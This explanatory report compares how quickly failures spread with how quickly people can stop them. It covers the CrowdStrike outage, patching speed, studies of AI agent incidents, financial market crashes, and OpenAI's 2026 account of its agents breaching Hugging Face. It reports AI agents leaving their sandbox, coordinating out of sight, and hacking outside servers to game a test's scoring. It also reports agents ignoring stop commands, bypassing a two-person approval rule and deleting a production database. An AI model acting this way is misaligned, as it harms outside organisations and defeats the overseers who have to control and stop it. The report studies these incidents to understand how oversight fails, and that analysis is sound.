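| 19th, 04:09 UTC | CrowdStrike releases the faulty file. |
| 19th, 05:27 UTC | It withdraws the file, 78 minutes later. |
| 22nd | It introduces automated repair techniques. |
| 24th | More than 97% of the affected type of software is back online, compared with before the update. |
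| 29th | About 99% is back online, within the normal weekly variation. |

Microsoft's *Helping our customers through the CrowdStrike outage* (2024) estimates that the file affected 8.5 million Windows devices, less than 1% of the total. That is an average of about 109,000 a minute. CrowdStrike's own delivery system sent the file to all its customers, so the fault didn't spread from one computer to another and had no doubling time. Computers that were offline until 05:27 were unaffected.

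CrowdStrike was quick to detect and withdraw the bad file, taking 78 minutes, but each computer failed in a single step, and withdrawing the file couldn't revive those that had already crashed. BNN Bloomberg's *CrowdStrike Crash Forces Manual Reboot of Affected Computers* (2024) reports that if restarting didn't work, someone had to start the computer in a restricted mode, find the faulty file and delete it. Technicians often couldn't make this repair remotely because the computers kept crashing. CrowdStrike's support staff told one customer that a machine might need as many as 15 restarts.

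Dark Reading reports an expert estimate that each machine took 15 minutes to repair, with an administrator physically present. If all 8.5 million machines had needed this repair, the work would have taken about 2.1 million hours, or more than a thousand years for one person working full-time. The real total was probably lower, since some machines recovered after a restart. Even with thousands of organisations working in parallel, getting back to 97% took nearly six days, about a hundred times as long as the faulty file was available.

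Delta Air Lines had one of the hardest recoveries. According to Fortune (2024), more than half of its systems ran on Windows, and its staff had to repair and restart each affected system by hand, then get the applications working together again. Southwest and Alaska, which didn't use CrowdStrike, had relatively few cancellations. A later Fortune (2024) report found that Delta had cancelled more than 7,000 flights by the time it returned to normal on 25 July, four days after most other large airlines had nearly recovered.

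The update spread over a network in moments, but the repair depended on how fast people could walk from one computer to the next. Physical friction therefore slowed only the recovery, whereas sceptics usually expect it to slow the harm.

### Releasing updates in stages

A *staged release* deliberately puts friction back into the delivery system. The developer first sends an update to a small test group, called a *canary*. If nothing goes wrong, the developer sends it to progressively larger groups, called *rings*. After each step the developer waits and watches for crashes, a pause known as *bake-in time*. If a problem appears, the developer withdraws the update before the next ring receives it.

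CrowdStrike already released new versions of its main software this way, and customers could choose to stay one or two versions behind. It applied neither precaution to the frequent instruction updates, which it wanted to deliver quickly because attackers change their methods quickly.

If the first ring had contained 1% of the 8.5 million devices and CrowdStrike had waited two hours before going further, about 85,000 computers would have crashed, because the company found and withdrew the faulty file within 78 minutes. At 15 minutes each, repairs would have taken about 21,000 hours instead of 2.1 million. The pause works only if it is longer than the time needed to detect the fault and withdraw the update. With a one-hour pause, the second ring would have received the file before CrowdStrike withdrew it.

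Releasing an update in stages delays protection for some customers. With five rings of customers and a two-hour wait between rings, an update takes eight hours to reach everyone, and until it does, some customers lack protection against a new attack. Staged release works best for faults that show up at once. A crash is hard to miss, but the small trial of OpenAI's flattering model didn't reveal its fault, because the people in the trial liked being flattered.

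By August 2024 CrowdStrike had begun releasing these updates to one group of computers after another and letting customers choose when and where to install them. SecurityWeek reports that Adam Meyers, a vice president at the company, later told a US congressional committee that the updates now go out gradually. CrowdStrike's *One Year Later* (2025) also describes a change meant to help with recovery, in which the software detects when a computer is crashing repeatedly and automatically puts it into safe mode. If that works as described, technicians would have to visit fewer computers in person. These are the company's own accounts, though, and it would take another faulty update to really test the changes.

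### Attackers are faster than patches

Staged release protects people from a supplier's mistakes but not from an attacker, who has no reason to start with 1% of the targets and wait. Against attackers, the most important time to respond is often before the attack, when a flaw is known and people can still fix it.

That time has shrunk greatly since Slammer. Google's threat researchers calculate a *time to exploit*, the number of days from a patch's release to attackers' first use of the flaw. Help Net Security's *Attackers are handing off access in 22 seconds, Mandiant finds* gives the average as 63 days in 2018, −1 day in 2024 and an estimated −7 days in 2025. A negative number means that, on average, attackers used the flaw before a patch existed.

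The average covers only flaws that attackers used, and a few that they used secretly for months can lower it a lot, so it doesn't mean that attackers exploit every flaw a week early. The number of *zero-days*, flaws that attackers exploit before a patch exists, hasn't risen steadily. Google counted 100 in 2023, 78 in 2024 and 90 in 2025 (Paganini, 2026). But Rapid7 (2026), a security company with products to sell, found that attackers exploited 146 newly disclosed serious flaws in 2025, up from 71 in 2024.

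Organisations have become slower at patching. Verizon's annual study of security breaches found that the median time to patch a flaw fully rose from 32 days to 43, as CyberScoop reports. More than 13,000 organisations fully fixed only 26% of the flaws that the US government lists as known to be exploited, down from 38% a year earlier, though they also had more of these flaws to fix. Help Net Security's *Verizon DBIR* (2026) reports that exploiting flaws has overtaken stolen passwords as attackers' most common way in, for the first time in the study's 19 years. The study's data run from November 2024 to October 2025.

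The figures of −7 and 43 days can't be subtracted to give a gap of 50 days, because one is a mean, the other is a median, and they come from different sets of flaws. If attackers exploit a flaw a week before its patch is released, even an organisation that installs the patch within an hour has been exposed for a week, and it needs a way other than patching to detect intruders.

Once attackers are inside a network, people may also have less time to act on the first warning. Criminal groups often specialise, so one group breaks in and another, such as a ransomware gang, takes over. *M-Trends 2026* (Kutscher, 2026) reports that the median time between the break-in and the handover fell from more than eight hours in 2022 to 22 seconds in 2025. The first group now often installs the second group's tools during the break-in. In 2022 an administrator who saw a minor alert typically had a working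 day before the more dangerous group arrived, but administrators now have to treat minor alerts as serious.

Detection has not sped up to match. Intruders went unnoticed for a median of 14 days in 2025, up from 11, and 122 days in espionage cases. These figures come from Google's security firm Mandiant and may not describe the average breach, because organisations typically call Mandiant in after something has gone wrong.

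### What AI changes, for attackers and defenders

Neither Slammer nor the CrowdStrike outage was an AI failure, and Kutscher writes that Mandiant does not regard 2025 as the year when AI directly caused breaches. But the speed at which the two incidents spread is still relevant to AI failures, because a network delivers a packet or an update equally fast whether a person or an AI system sent it, deliberately or by mistake. A technician still needs 15 minutes per computer afterwards.

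Slammer's doubling time was short because the worm was tiny, and an AI system that tried to spread by copying a large model would face much more physical friction. If the model's weights took up one terabyte, copying them over a connection of 100 megabits a second, the speed Moore and colleagues use as their example for Slammer's victims, would take about 22 hours. At 10 gigabits a second it would take about 13 minutes, and the receiving machine would also need enough specialised chips to run the model. But the AI system could do harm without copying itself, by working on distant computers from one data centre.

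AI may make the most difference by reducing the time attackers spend working. Worms are fast because someone has already decided what they will do. An intrusion into a particular company is usually slower, because someone has to explore the network and work out each step. To measure how much of this work AI can do, the UK AI Security Institute uses a simulated 32-step attack on a corporate network, which it estimates would take a person 20 hours. In April 2026, it reported that Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview was the first model to complete the attack, succeeding in three of ten attempts. The model averaged 22 steps, compared with 16 for Claude Opus 4.6, which came out in February.

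A person working eight-hour days would need two and a half days to do 20 hours of work, which would give defenders at least two nights in which the attack did not advance. An AI agent can work through the night, so it would finish in less than a day even if it worked no faster than a person. Whoever runs it can also start many copies at once.

The simulation was easier than a real attack because no defenders were watching the network and the model wasn't penalised for setting off alarms. The scores also count completed steps, so they don't show how long the model took. They are evidence that the need for skilled labour is becoming a weaker friction, but not that an AI could take over a well-defended company's network in an afternoon. However, real networks are no longer beyond AI agents' reach, as OpenAI's agents showed at Hugging Face in July 2026.

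Defenders can use the same ability to find and fix flaws before attackers exploit them. Mozilla said in April 2026 that a single release of its Firefox browser fixed 271 flaws that Mythos Preview had found. Google's *Read our new report on AI-powered threats and our latest defenses* describes a case in which an attacker already had a zero-day exploit that Google believes was developed with AI, the first it had seen. The attacker planned to use it widely, but Google says its early discovery of the exploit may have prevented that.

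It is unclear who gains more. Defenders have the source code and can search it before release, and a fix protects every user who installs it. An attacker needs only one flaw that somebody has left open. For the defenders, finding the flaw is also only the first step:

time to protection = time to find the flaw + time to write the patch + time to install it.

AI can greatly shorten the first two steps, finding and fixing a flaw. If those steps take 30 days and installing the patch takes 43, the median in Verizon's study, an organisation is protected after 73 days. If AI cuts the first two steps to one day, protection arrives after 44 days. The organisation is still exposed for six weeks, and attackers who use AI to find the flaw just as quickly have most of that time to exploit it. Browsers that update themselves can be protected much sooner than hospital equipment that someone has to take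 out of service.

Installing patches faster seems to conflict only slightly with the testing needed to prevent another faulty update like CrowdStrike's. The five-ring release described earlier takes eight hours, less than 1% of 43 days, so a supplier can keep the rings and an organisation can still patch far sooner than most do. An eight-hour release would be too slow to stop a worm that spreads in ten minutes. Machines still unpatched when the worm arrives depend on automatic defences set up beforehand.

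## How long do people have to notice and stop a failing AI agent?

An AI agent can take hundreds of steps before the person who started it looks at any of them. How long that person has to catch a mistake depends on what the agent is allowed to do and how often anyone checks it. The direct evidence comes from cases where something went wrong.

### 695 recorded failures

Wang and colleagues, whose study supplied the case of the founder's deleted database, started from two public lists of AI incidents that held 3,754 records in June 2026. They searched for known agent products, the lists' own "agentic" tag, and "agent" or "bot" in the titles, which left 950 candidates after they removed duplicates. They checked each against its news reports and dropped 255 because the system was not an agent, nothing had gone wrong, or the failure didn't arise between the agent and people. They also sampled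 280 of the records their search had not picked up and found that 23 belonged in the study, so they probably missed more than 200 in total.

Two researchers sorted the remaining 695 incidents into 12 kinds of failure, and an incident could count under several. They also coded how much the agent did by itself. Their definition of an agent includes chatbots and voice assistants, so in about two-thirds of the incidents a person took part at every step. In the rest, the agent led the work and people only delegated, approved or watched.

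| Kind of failure | All incidents | Person involved at each step | Agent leading the work |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody noticed the error before it affected later actions or other people | 152 | 114 | 38 |
| People could see the failure but had no time to prevent its effect | 60 | 6 | 54 |
| An attempt to stop the system or hand over to a person failed | 42 | 25 | 17 |
| Nobody could undo the harm or put it right | 42 | 22 | 20 |
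| All 695 incidents | 695 | 453 | 242 |

Wang and colleagues warn that these counts cover publicly recorded incidents and don't measure how common each failure is. They draw no conclusions from differences between the counts. The lists probably overrepresent severe cases and cases reported in English. Incidents involving agents that act more independently are also mostly recent, so comparing the columns partly means comparing newer systems with older ones.

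The most important gap for the sceptics' argument is that failures caught inside an organisation rarely become public. If people stop 99 out of 100 failing agents before any harm occurs, the lists will mostly contain the one they didn't stop in time. The study can therefore show what happens when people react too late, but not how often they react in time.

With that caution, 54 of the 242 incidents in the last column (22%) left no time to prevent the effect, compared with about 1% of incidents where a person was involved throughout. This is to be expected, since an agent's mistake can do harm without a person acting on it first.

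But three-quarters of the unnoticed failures happened with a person involved at each step. The consultancy Deloitte gave an Australian government department an A$440,000 report that contained invented references, which an academic outside the firm found only after publication. A coding agent from the company Lovable, working more independently, wrote a login check that let in the people it should have blocked. More than 170 applications went out with the fault, and one of them exposed 18,697 user records.

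### Three failures by the clock

The shortest interval in the study was about nine seconds. In that time, a coding agent doing a routine job on a test system at PocketOS deleted the company's production database and the backups stored with it. The agent used an access token that was issued for managing web addresses but also allowed deletions. The guideline for chemical plants described earlier allows an operator at least 20 minutes to respond, which is more than 130 times as long.

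A narrower token would have prevented the PocketOS deletion. A hosting service that held every deletion for 24 hours would also have prevented it, because somebody would have had a day to cancel it. More attentive supervision would have made no difference. Wang and colleagues make the general point that people can undo an action only if the system was designed to keep what they need to undo it.

A director at Meta who works on AI alignment had more warning and still couldn't stop her agent in time. She saw it start deleting her email in bulk and repeatedly sent commands from her phone telling it to stop. It continued until she reached her computer and ended the process, by which time it had permanently deleted more than 200 messages. She noticed the problem almost immediately, so the loss depended on how fast the agent deleted messages and how long she took to get to the computer.

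Her commands reached the agent as further instructions, through the same channel as the original task. Wang and colleagues argue that an agent can weigh such a message against its other instructions but can't cross a real boundary. In their cases, people who regained control generally did so from outside the conversation, through a second device, an administrator or, when a voice assistant played loud music at 2 a.m. in an empty flat, the police.

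Delegating a task to an AI agent can remove a safeguard, as happened with Amazon's coding agent Kiro. According to Wang and colleagues, Kiro was assigned to fix a bug in December 2025. Changes to live systems normally needed approval from two people, but Kiro inherited an engineer's elevated access and could bypass the rule. It decided to delete and recreate the environment it was working on, which took one of Amazon's cloud services offline in mainland China for about 13 hours. At least one similar outage had happened in the previous few months, but Amazon tightened its review rules only after this one.

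The two-person rule was designed to give people time to stop a bad change, because a colleague had to review it before it took effect. Kiro's inherited permissions let it skip that review, which left no time to intervene, and the 13 hours that followed were spent on repairs.

### The incidents at AI developers

The cases above involve customers who had limited ways to inspect or stop an agent. AI developers should be better able to do both, since they run the models themselves and keep detailed logs. Their 2026 incidents are also better documented, although several relevant dates are missing.

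| Incident | Start | Detection | Containment | Public disclosure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's agents reach the internet without permission during training | By 26 May | About 26 May, by an internal team | 5–6 July | 5 August |
| OpenAI's agents attack Hugging Face, as OpenAI experienced it | 11 July | 19 July, linked to the attack on 20 July | From 20 July | 21 July |
| The same attack, as Hugging Face experienced it | 11 July | | | 16 July |
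| Anthropic's models breach three outside organisations | April | | | 30 July |
| OpenAI's agents probe US government websites | Summer | | | By 25 September |

The dates for OpenAI's training and the Hugging Face attack come mainly from OpenAI's technical report of August 2026. Anadolu Agency reported Anthropic's disclosure in July 2026, and the Associated Press reported the probing of government sites that September. Anthropic's breaches happened during badly configured tests, and its Mythos 5 model published a malicious package that ran on 15 systems. The public learned of the breaches three to four months after they began. Anthropic could have known earlier, so this is an upper limit on how long detection took. The AISI test agents described earlier went unnoticed for up to three days.

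Of these cases, only the Hugging Face attack has enough dates to compare when people responded with when the harm happened. OpenAI's staff had seen signs of what the agents were doing long before the attack.

| Date | What staff noticed | What they did | Time before the breach |
|---|---|---|---|
| About 26 May | Agents leaving messages for one another and reaching the internet | The leaders who handled the July incident did not grasp the significance of this activity | 46 days |
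| 27 June | An alert about scanning inside the research network, which responders traced to a cybersecurity test | On-call staff advised that they didn't need to stop the test | 14 days |
| 5 July | An outage, then an unauthorised administrator account | They took the affected service offline, rebuilt it and resumed the tests on 7 July | 6 days |

By the definition used so far, the detection delay ended by 27 June, because by then people who could have stopped the test knew that agents were misusing the network. That left a response window of two weeks before the breach, far longer than it takes to cancel a test, but nobody cancelled it. The responders had noticed unusual activity but had not recognised it as the start of something serious. A response window is useful only once somebody understands enough to act, and by that measure OpenAI's detection delay lasted until 19 July.

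OpenAI concedes that some of the early signals could have prompted an earlier response. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), rebuilding the service on 5 and 6 July wiped the agents' message board only as a side effect. The rebuilt service came online at 01:16 UTC on 6 July, and less than 47 hours later, at 00:06 on 8 July, agents were using it to reach the internet again.

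### How quickly the attack grew

*Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) examines what the agents did next. Hjalmar Wijk and Ajeya Cotra work at METR, which evaluates AI models, and Ryan Greenblatt is chief scientist at the safety group Redwood Research. They spent six days at OpenAI and had access to more than a thousand transcripts.

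On the evening of 8 July, an agent stuck on an impossible task left a request for help where other agents could find it. Within a few hours, more than 50 agents had joined. Going from one participant to 50 takes 5.6 doublings, so the group at first doubled roughly once an hour or faster. About 1,200 agents eventually took part, and about 700 of them joined the attack on Hugging Face. Growth depended partly on OpenAI, which launched more batches of agents on 10 and 11 July. The group could not grow larger than the number of agents OpenAI launched.

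By the end of 13 July the agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files. At ten seconds each, a person would need about 194 hours to read them, longer than the whole episode lasted. Noticing it in time therefore required software that scanned for warning signs.

The breach began on Saturday 11 July, when a Hugging Face server returned confidential settings to an agent at 04:38 UTC. At 16:07, an agent ran its first command on one of the company's servers. In under 13 hours, the agents went from running commands in a single server process to having administrator-level access across several groups of servers. Even if Hugging Face had noticed the first leak immediately, it would have had only about a day to stop the agents from gaining that access.

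OpenAI's alert came eight days after the breach began. Stopping the visible activity then took much less time than finding every place where the model was still running. Responders began stopping the tests soon after the alert and removed the agents' accounts in the first hours of 20 July. They reported all work involving that family of models shut down by 23 July, but found and shut down one more version on 29 July, ten days after the alert.

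OpenAI has since expanded the software that monitors its models' written reasoning, which is meant to notify staff within 30 minutes of finding something suspicious. If staff can't establish within another 30 minutes that the alert is false, they are expected to pause the activity. OpenAI says this monitoring would have alerted its security team more than a day before the breach. If so, a response within an hour would easily have been fast enough.

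OpenAI made that estimate itself, in hindsight. The staff who answered the 27 June alert also had plenty of time and decided to let the test run, so the more important change may be the rule that staff should pause when in doubt. No outsider has publicly checked this part of the account. Fortune (2026) reports that OpenAI asked METR and Redwood to look only at events from 7 to 13 July, and Wijk and colleagues confirm that OpenAI's investigation process was outside their scope.

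### What kept the damage small?

The agents had enough access to do far more harm than they did. OpenAI reports that they ran code on 41 Hugging Face servers, downloaded four private code repositories and took production passwords and keys. According to Shivam's *How OpenAI's rogue AI broke into Hugging Face and kept exploring*, Hugging Face counted about 17,600 actions by the attackers and said the only customer content they reached was test solutions in five datasets. OpenAI's later report adds private files from a second cybersecurity test, CyberGym. The breach was serious, but Hugging Face kept operating and the agents don't appear to have destroyed its customers' data.

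The main reason seems to be that the agents were trying to pass a cybersecurity test. They wrongly believed that the scoring software would check how they had found their answers, and they broke into Hugging Face mostly for clues about how that software worked. A Hugging Face employee who helped write the company's account told Fortune (2026) that the agent "wasn't trying to break things" and had behaved somewhat cautiously.

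The agents' reservations about hacking did little to slow the attack. Wijk and colleagues found that agents recognised that it was unethical and outside their task, yet over 90% of those active on the message board at the time quickly joined in. An attacker that wanted to delete data would have needed only seconds once it had administrator access, as the PocketOS incident showed. To prevent that kind of harm, Hugging Face would have had to stop the attack on the first night.

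Hugging Face's security staff and software also helped by detecting and stopping the intrusion, without knowing who was behind it. The attack was already fading, so it is hard to judge how much this limited the damage without knowing what time they acted. By the morning of 12 July, many of the agents' runs had ended, including those of all the main coordinators that Wijk and colleagues identified, and the break-in had turned up little that helped with the scoring. A limit on how long each agent could run had unintentionally curbed the attack.

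Hugging Face could protect its own systems but couldn't switch off the agents at their source. OpenAI contacted it on 17 July only as a worried customer. Two days later, agents attacking OpenAI's own infrastructure set off the alert. OpenAI says this attack was separate from the chain of events that led to the Hugging Face breach. On 20 July the two companies compared their investigations and found the same stolen credentials in both. Hugging Face had also found the name of an OpenAI server in its records, so it might eventually have traced the attack on its own. But OpenAI would probably have taken longer to notice if the agents had left its systems alone after 13 July.

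On 19 July, the failure started again after the original runs had ended. Agents based on a different model found signing keys and code that the earlier agents had left behind, and used them to regain administrator access to OpenAI's service.

The sceptics fairly object to generalising from this case, because OpenAI had deliberately switched off safeguards that its commercial products have. In preliminary tests, it found that the agents' tendency to compromise outside systems could fall more than a hundredfold with the instructions and software it uses in those products. Reducing 700 attackers to about seven would be a large improvement, but the message board began with a single agent's request for help, and one agent's discovery was available to all the others.

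### What a working stop requires

In *The Law of Stop*, law professor Oren Perez (2026) argues that the usual picture of a red button leaves out most of what stopping something involves. Perez's example is an escalator at a station near Boston, where a man fell at the bottom in February 2026 and his shirt tightened around his throat. Riders could see the danger, and any of them could have pressed the marked, working stop button, but they passed him for more than twenty minutes until a transit employee stopped the escalator. The man died ten days later.

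Perez argues that stopping a system raises four questions: what people can technically halt, who has the authority to halt it, what evidence justifies halting it, and whose knowledge counts in the decision. These questions are easy to answer for an escalator but hard for an AI agent, because several companies may control different parts of the agent, halting one part can leave others running, and a capable agent may work around attempts to stop it.

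OpenAI had trouble responding to AI failures in the summer of 2026. Responders could end a test, but they needed ten days to find every running version of the model. OpenAI now plans to specify who may pause or end an activity, and is building tools that end a test automatically if the person on call doesn't answer. The evidence from 27 June was enough to start an investigation, but the people on duty judged it too weak to justify stopping the test. The leaders handling the July outage didn't know that a team had seen the agents communicating in May.

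The main effect of the new 30-minute rule is that staff need a reason to let the agent continue, whereas previously they needed a reason to stop it. This will produce more unnecessary pauses, which do little harm in an internal test but a great deal in a hospital's booking system. A company can set a lower threshold for stopping when a pause is safe and causes little disruption.

Perez also studied how often people stop harmful AI systems. Two language models from different companies independently coded some 1,400 incidents under a protocol fixed in advance. In about 80% of the 1,213 incidents that Perez retained, nobody stopped the system. For informational, economic and social harms, people mostly lacked the legal or institutional power to intervene, while for physical harms and agents they mostly lacked the technical means. As in Wang and colleagues' study, the public record is biased,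 because an agent that somebody stops at once rarely makes the news.

So far, the law provides little guidance on stopping a failing AI agent. Perez surveyed 40 AI governance instruments from the United States, Europe, China, South Korea and Vietnam and found binding requirements about stopping in only seven. None fully explains how to coordinate a stop, what to preserve or when the system may run again.

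Governments can still stop a model quickly when one company runs it. On 12 June 2026, the US government ordered Anthropic to bar foreign nationals from its Fable 5 and Mythos 5 models. According to an Axios report that Perez cites, the company had 90 minutes to take Fable down. Anthropic couldn't sort its users by nationality, so it withdrew both models from everyone, and full access didn't return until 1 July. The order was an export-control measure, not a response to a failing agent. It suggests that a central operator can cut off a model in an hour or two, but may have to cut it off for every user. Nobody can withdraw a model this way once its weights are available to download.

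A stop also has to last until the problem is fixed. OpenAI resumed its tests on 7 July, before the people in charge understood that the agents had been cooperating, and the agents were back on the internet just after midnight. Anthropic's models returned in stages, after the company trained a filter to block the weakness the government had cited. Perez thinks current rules almost entirely neglect this part of the process.

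Perez proposes requiring a working means of interruption at every point where somebody could halt an agent. For PocketOS, that could have meant a token the owner could revoke and a hosting service that could refuse a deletion. Perez would also give authorities emergency power to order a halt at the level of the underlying infrastructure, such as cloud computing, and give supervisors and independent evaluators access to the evidence needed to decide whether to stop an agent. Because some stops will still fail or come too late, the proposals also include safeguards for those cases. At PocketOS, the most useful safeguard would have been a backup that the agent couldn't reach with its token.

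## What have fast failures in financial markets shown?

Long before AI agents existed, trading firms used machines that acted too fast for anyone to supervise. Exchanges record the time of every order, so investigators can reconstruct a market failure much more precisely than most incidents involving AI agents. Sceptics cite this history because markets recovered and the rules improved, while their critics point to how much money moved before anyone understood why.

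Official reports cover three failures in detail. The times below are for New York.

| Failure | Start | Detection | Stop | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flash Crash, 6 May 2010 | 14:32, a large automated sale begins | 14:45:28, by exchange software | Five-second halt at 14:45:28 | About $1 trillion in share value, mostly regained by about 15:00 |
| Knight Capital, 1 August 2012 | 09:30, the market opens | At the open, by senior staff (automatic e-mails from 08:01 went unread) | About 10:15 | More than $460 million |
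| Silicon Valley Bank, March 2023 | 8 March, the bank announces a loss | 9 March, customers ask for $42 billion | 10 March, regulators close the bank | An estimated $16.1 billion for the deposit insurance fund |

### The Flash Crash

On 6 May 2010 US share prices were already falling, partly because of worries about Greece's debt. At 14:32 an investment firm started a program to sell 75,000 *E-mini* contracts, which are futures that follow the S&P 500, an index of large US companies. The contracts were worth about $4 billion. *Findings Regarding the Market Events of May 6, 2010* (2010), the official report by the US market regulators, the CFTC and SEC, traces that day's crash to this sale. The firm set the program to sell 9% of the previous minute's trading volume, whatever the price. Fast traders bought some of the contracts and quickly resold them to one another. This raised the trading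 volume, so the program sold faster.

By 14:45 the program had sold about 35,000 contracts. FOW's *Big E-Mini trade on a bad day caused flash crash, say regulators* reports that all investors reducing their holdings had sold about 80,000 since 14:32, while those adding to theirs had bought only about 50,000. Preliminary figures from the SEC and CFTC (2010) show the S&P 500 down 4.35% on the day at 14:40 and 8.58% at its lowest point, a few minutes later.

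CME Group, which runs the exchange where E-minis trade, had software that paused trading when prices were about to fall too far at once. In its testimony about the crash, CME Group (2010) said the pause was triggered when the price fell 12.75 points, or about 1.2%, in half a second, although traders had sold only 1,100 contracts. For the next five seconds, traders could place, change or cancel orders, but the exchange matched none of them. When trading resumed, the price steadied and then rose by more than 40 points. The pause lasted ten times as long as the fall, which was long enough for other trading programs to respond but too short for nearly all people.

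The original program kept selling until 14:51, while the market was rising. The halt therefore seems to have helped before anyone had found the cause or switched it off.

The halt may not have ended the crash by itself. *The Flash Crash*, a study of the exchange's trading records, found that buyers who wanted to hold the contracts eventually stepped in and pushed prices up, and they might have done so without a pause. It also found that high-frequency traders, whose programs buy and sell within seconds, didn't cause the crash, since they traded much as they had on the three previous days.

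The halt also applied only to futures. At about 14:45 a second crisis began in individual shares, as many automated traders withdrew and left almost nobody to buy. Some shares sold for a penny and others for $100,000. That evening the exchanges agreed to cancel more than 20,000 trades made at prices at least 60% above or below those of moments earlier.

### How trading halts work

A market-wide circuit breaker stops all US share trading for 15 minutes if the S&P 500 falls 7% below the previous day's close. A fall of 13% stops it for another 15 minutes, and a fall of 20% closes the market for the day. The first two limits don't apply in the last 35 minutes of trading. During a halt, traders can cancel orders and enter new ones. Each exchange then collects the orders for a share and reopens trading at the single price that matches the most orders, so no seller has to accept whatever the first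 buyer offers.

The limits on single stocks work continuously. For the shares of large companies, the exchanges calculate an average price over the previous five minutes and, for most of the day, refuse any trade more than 5% above or below it. A share worth $40 can therefore no longer sell for a penny a minute later. If the price stays at the edge of the permitted range for 15 seconds, trading in that share pauses for five minutes. Smaller and cheaper shares have wider ranges.

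Neither rule was in force on 6 May 2010. The market-wide circuit breakers of the time triggered only if the Dow Jones index fell at least 10%, and it fell about 9%. Today's 7% limit would have stopped trading that afternoon.

Trading halts are quick because software triggers them automatically when a price reaches a limit, so nobody has to diagnose the problem or get permission to stop. Most investors lose little by waiting 15 minutes, so regulators can set the limits low enough to cause some unnecessary halts. Much of the damage is also reversible, because a trade is an entry in a record. In 2010, the shares and money didn't change hands until three days after a trade, which left time to review the worst trades and cancel them. That interval is now one day.

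The tools have been used often since. The 7% limit stopped the US market four times in March 2020, as Covid-19 spread. investingLive's *CME says it intervened to prevent 'even harder' falls on equity futures* (2018) describes several ten-second pauses in futures trading one night in December 2018. CME said the pauses had prevented steeper falls. That is plausible, but CME was judging its own system.

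A badly set limit can make matters worse. In January 2016 China introduced a circuit breaker that stopped trading for 15 minutes after a 5% fall and closed the market after 7%. The limits were so close together that once the first halt ended, investors had a reason to sell before the second. The market closed early on two of the first four trading days, the second time within half an hour of opening, and regulators withdrew the rule. In the United States, single-stock limits paused trading nearly 1,300 times on 24 August 2015, which made it harder to value funds that held those shares.

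### Knight Capital searches for the fault

A market-wide halt is little help when one firm is buying some shares and selling others, because the index may hardly move. Knight Capital was a broker that handled about a tenth of all trading in US shares. The SEC's order *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013) describes how an automated system at the firm placed millions of trading orders by mistake. Knight accepted the SEC's order without admitting or denying its findings.

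The system split customers' large orders into smaller ones and sent them to exchanges. It still contained a function called Power Peg, which Knight had stopped using in 2003. Power Peg used a counter to determine when it had bought or sold enough. In 2005 programmers moved the counter elsewhere in the code and didn't test whether Power Peg still worked.

In July 2012 Knight wrote new code to replace Power Peg and reused its on-off setting. It installed the code in stages over several days, but a technician missed one of the eight servers and nobody checked. When orders with that setting arrived on 1 August, seven servers processed them correctly. The eighth ran Power Peg, which kept sending orders because it had no working counter.

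Knight Capital's staged release failed because the fault was in the server that had not received the update. Each updated server that worked correctly was evidence that the new code was sound, but provided no evidence about the old code.

Knight had a warning an hour and a half before the market opened, which was ample time to delay using the new setting. From 08:01, an internal system sent staff 97 e-mails that named the order system and reported the error "Power Peg disabled". But Knight hadn't designed the messages as alerts, and staff generally didn't read them.

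At 09:30 senior staff saw a large number of shares building up in an account that held unmatched trades. The monitoring tool did not show the account's limit or raise an alarm, and it could not block orders. Staff couldn't quickly tell where the shares were coming from, so the technology team looked for the fault while the system kept trading. In one attempted repair, the team removed the new code from the seven servers that had been working correctly, and those servers then began running Power Peg too.

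Knight Capital made 4 million trades in about 45 minutes while processing 212 customer orders. It ended up owning $3.5 billion of shares it didn't want and owing $3.15 billion of other shares. It lost more than $460 million getting out of these positions, which pushed it close to bankruptcy, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Knight Capital's massive trading error results in $12-million SEC fine* (2013).

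An automatic limit would have greatly reduced Knight's loss. If the unwanted positions grew steadily, they grew by about $2.5 million a second. The account had a $2 million limit, but nothing enforced it, and the faulty orders would have passed it in less than a second. Even an enforced limit of $100 million would have stopped the orders after about 41 seconds, and if losses were proportional to the size of the positions, Knight would have lost about $7 million.

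The fault was detected almost immediately, but the response was slow because staff tried to understand it before disconnecting the system. The SEC found that they had no clear guidance on when to disconnect. Disconnecting would have interrupted customers' real orders, which went through the same system, but that harm was small compared with losses of $10 million a minute. Cancelling trades didn't rescue the firm, because the New York Stock Exchange cancelled them only in the six stocks whose prices had moved furthest. It let the other trades stand because the people on the other side had bought and sold in good faith.

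### Silicon Valley Bank and the speed of persuasion

Silicon Valley Bank's customers withdrew their money quickly, but the weakness that led to its failure took about a year to develop and was visible in the bank's accounts. The bank had put much of its customers' money into long-term bonds, which lost value as interest rates rose from 0.25% in March 2022 to 4.5% that December. The Federal Reserve (2023) called the failure "a textbook case of mismanagement" and said its own supervisors had not acted forcefully enough.

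The Federal Reserve inspector general's *Material Loss Review of Silicon Valley Bank* (2023) describes a two-day bank run. On 8 March 2023 the bank said it had lost $1.8 billion selling bonds and planned to raise $2 billion. The next day customers asked to withdraw about $42 billion, a quarter of all deposits. On 10 March they asked for another $100 billion, which the bank couldn't pay, and California's regulator closed it. Over the two days, customers tried to withdraw about 86% of the deposits. Washington Mutual, which failed in 2008, lost $16.7 billion in deposits over its last ten days.

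Customers heard about the danger from one another. Company founders used private message boards and Slack channels to urge others to withdraw their money, and then moved money in minutes by app or telephone, according to PBS's *Bank runs used to be slow*. Cookson, Fox and colleagues (2024) found a large spike before the failure in Twitter posts by apparent depositors who said they were withdrawing their money. They call the openness and speed of this coordination unprecedented.

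The St. Louis Fed's *Understanding the Speed and Size of Bank Runs in Historical Comparison* (2023) compares the run on Silicon Valley Bank with severe runs in 1984 and 2008, and attributes only part of its extra speed to technology. Many of the bank's customers had the same venture-capital backers, so they were likely to hear the same advice at the same time. About 94% of the bank's deposits were above the $250,000 insurance limit or otherwise uninsured.

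Depositors were also easy to persuade because they had a financial incentive to leave. Suppose a company had $5 million in the bank and its founder saw only a 2% chance of a failure that would cost 10% of the uninsured part. Staying would cost the company $9,500 on average, while moving the money would cost almost nothing. Narayanan and Kapoor's doubts about AI persuasion don't apply here, because each depositor was acting in their own interest, even though their combined withdrawals destroyed the bank. A false rumour could persuade depositors in the same way, and an AI system could write one as easily as a person could.

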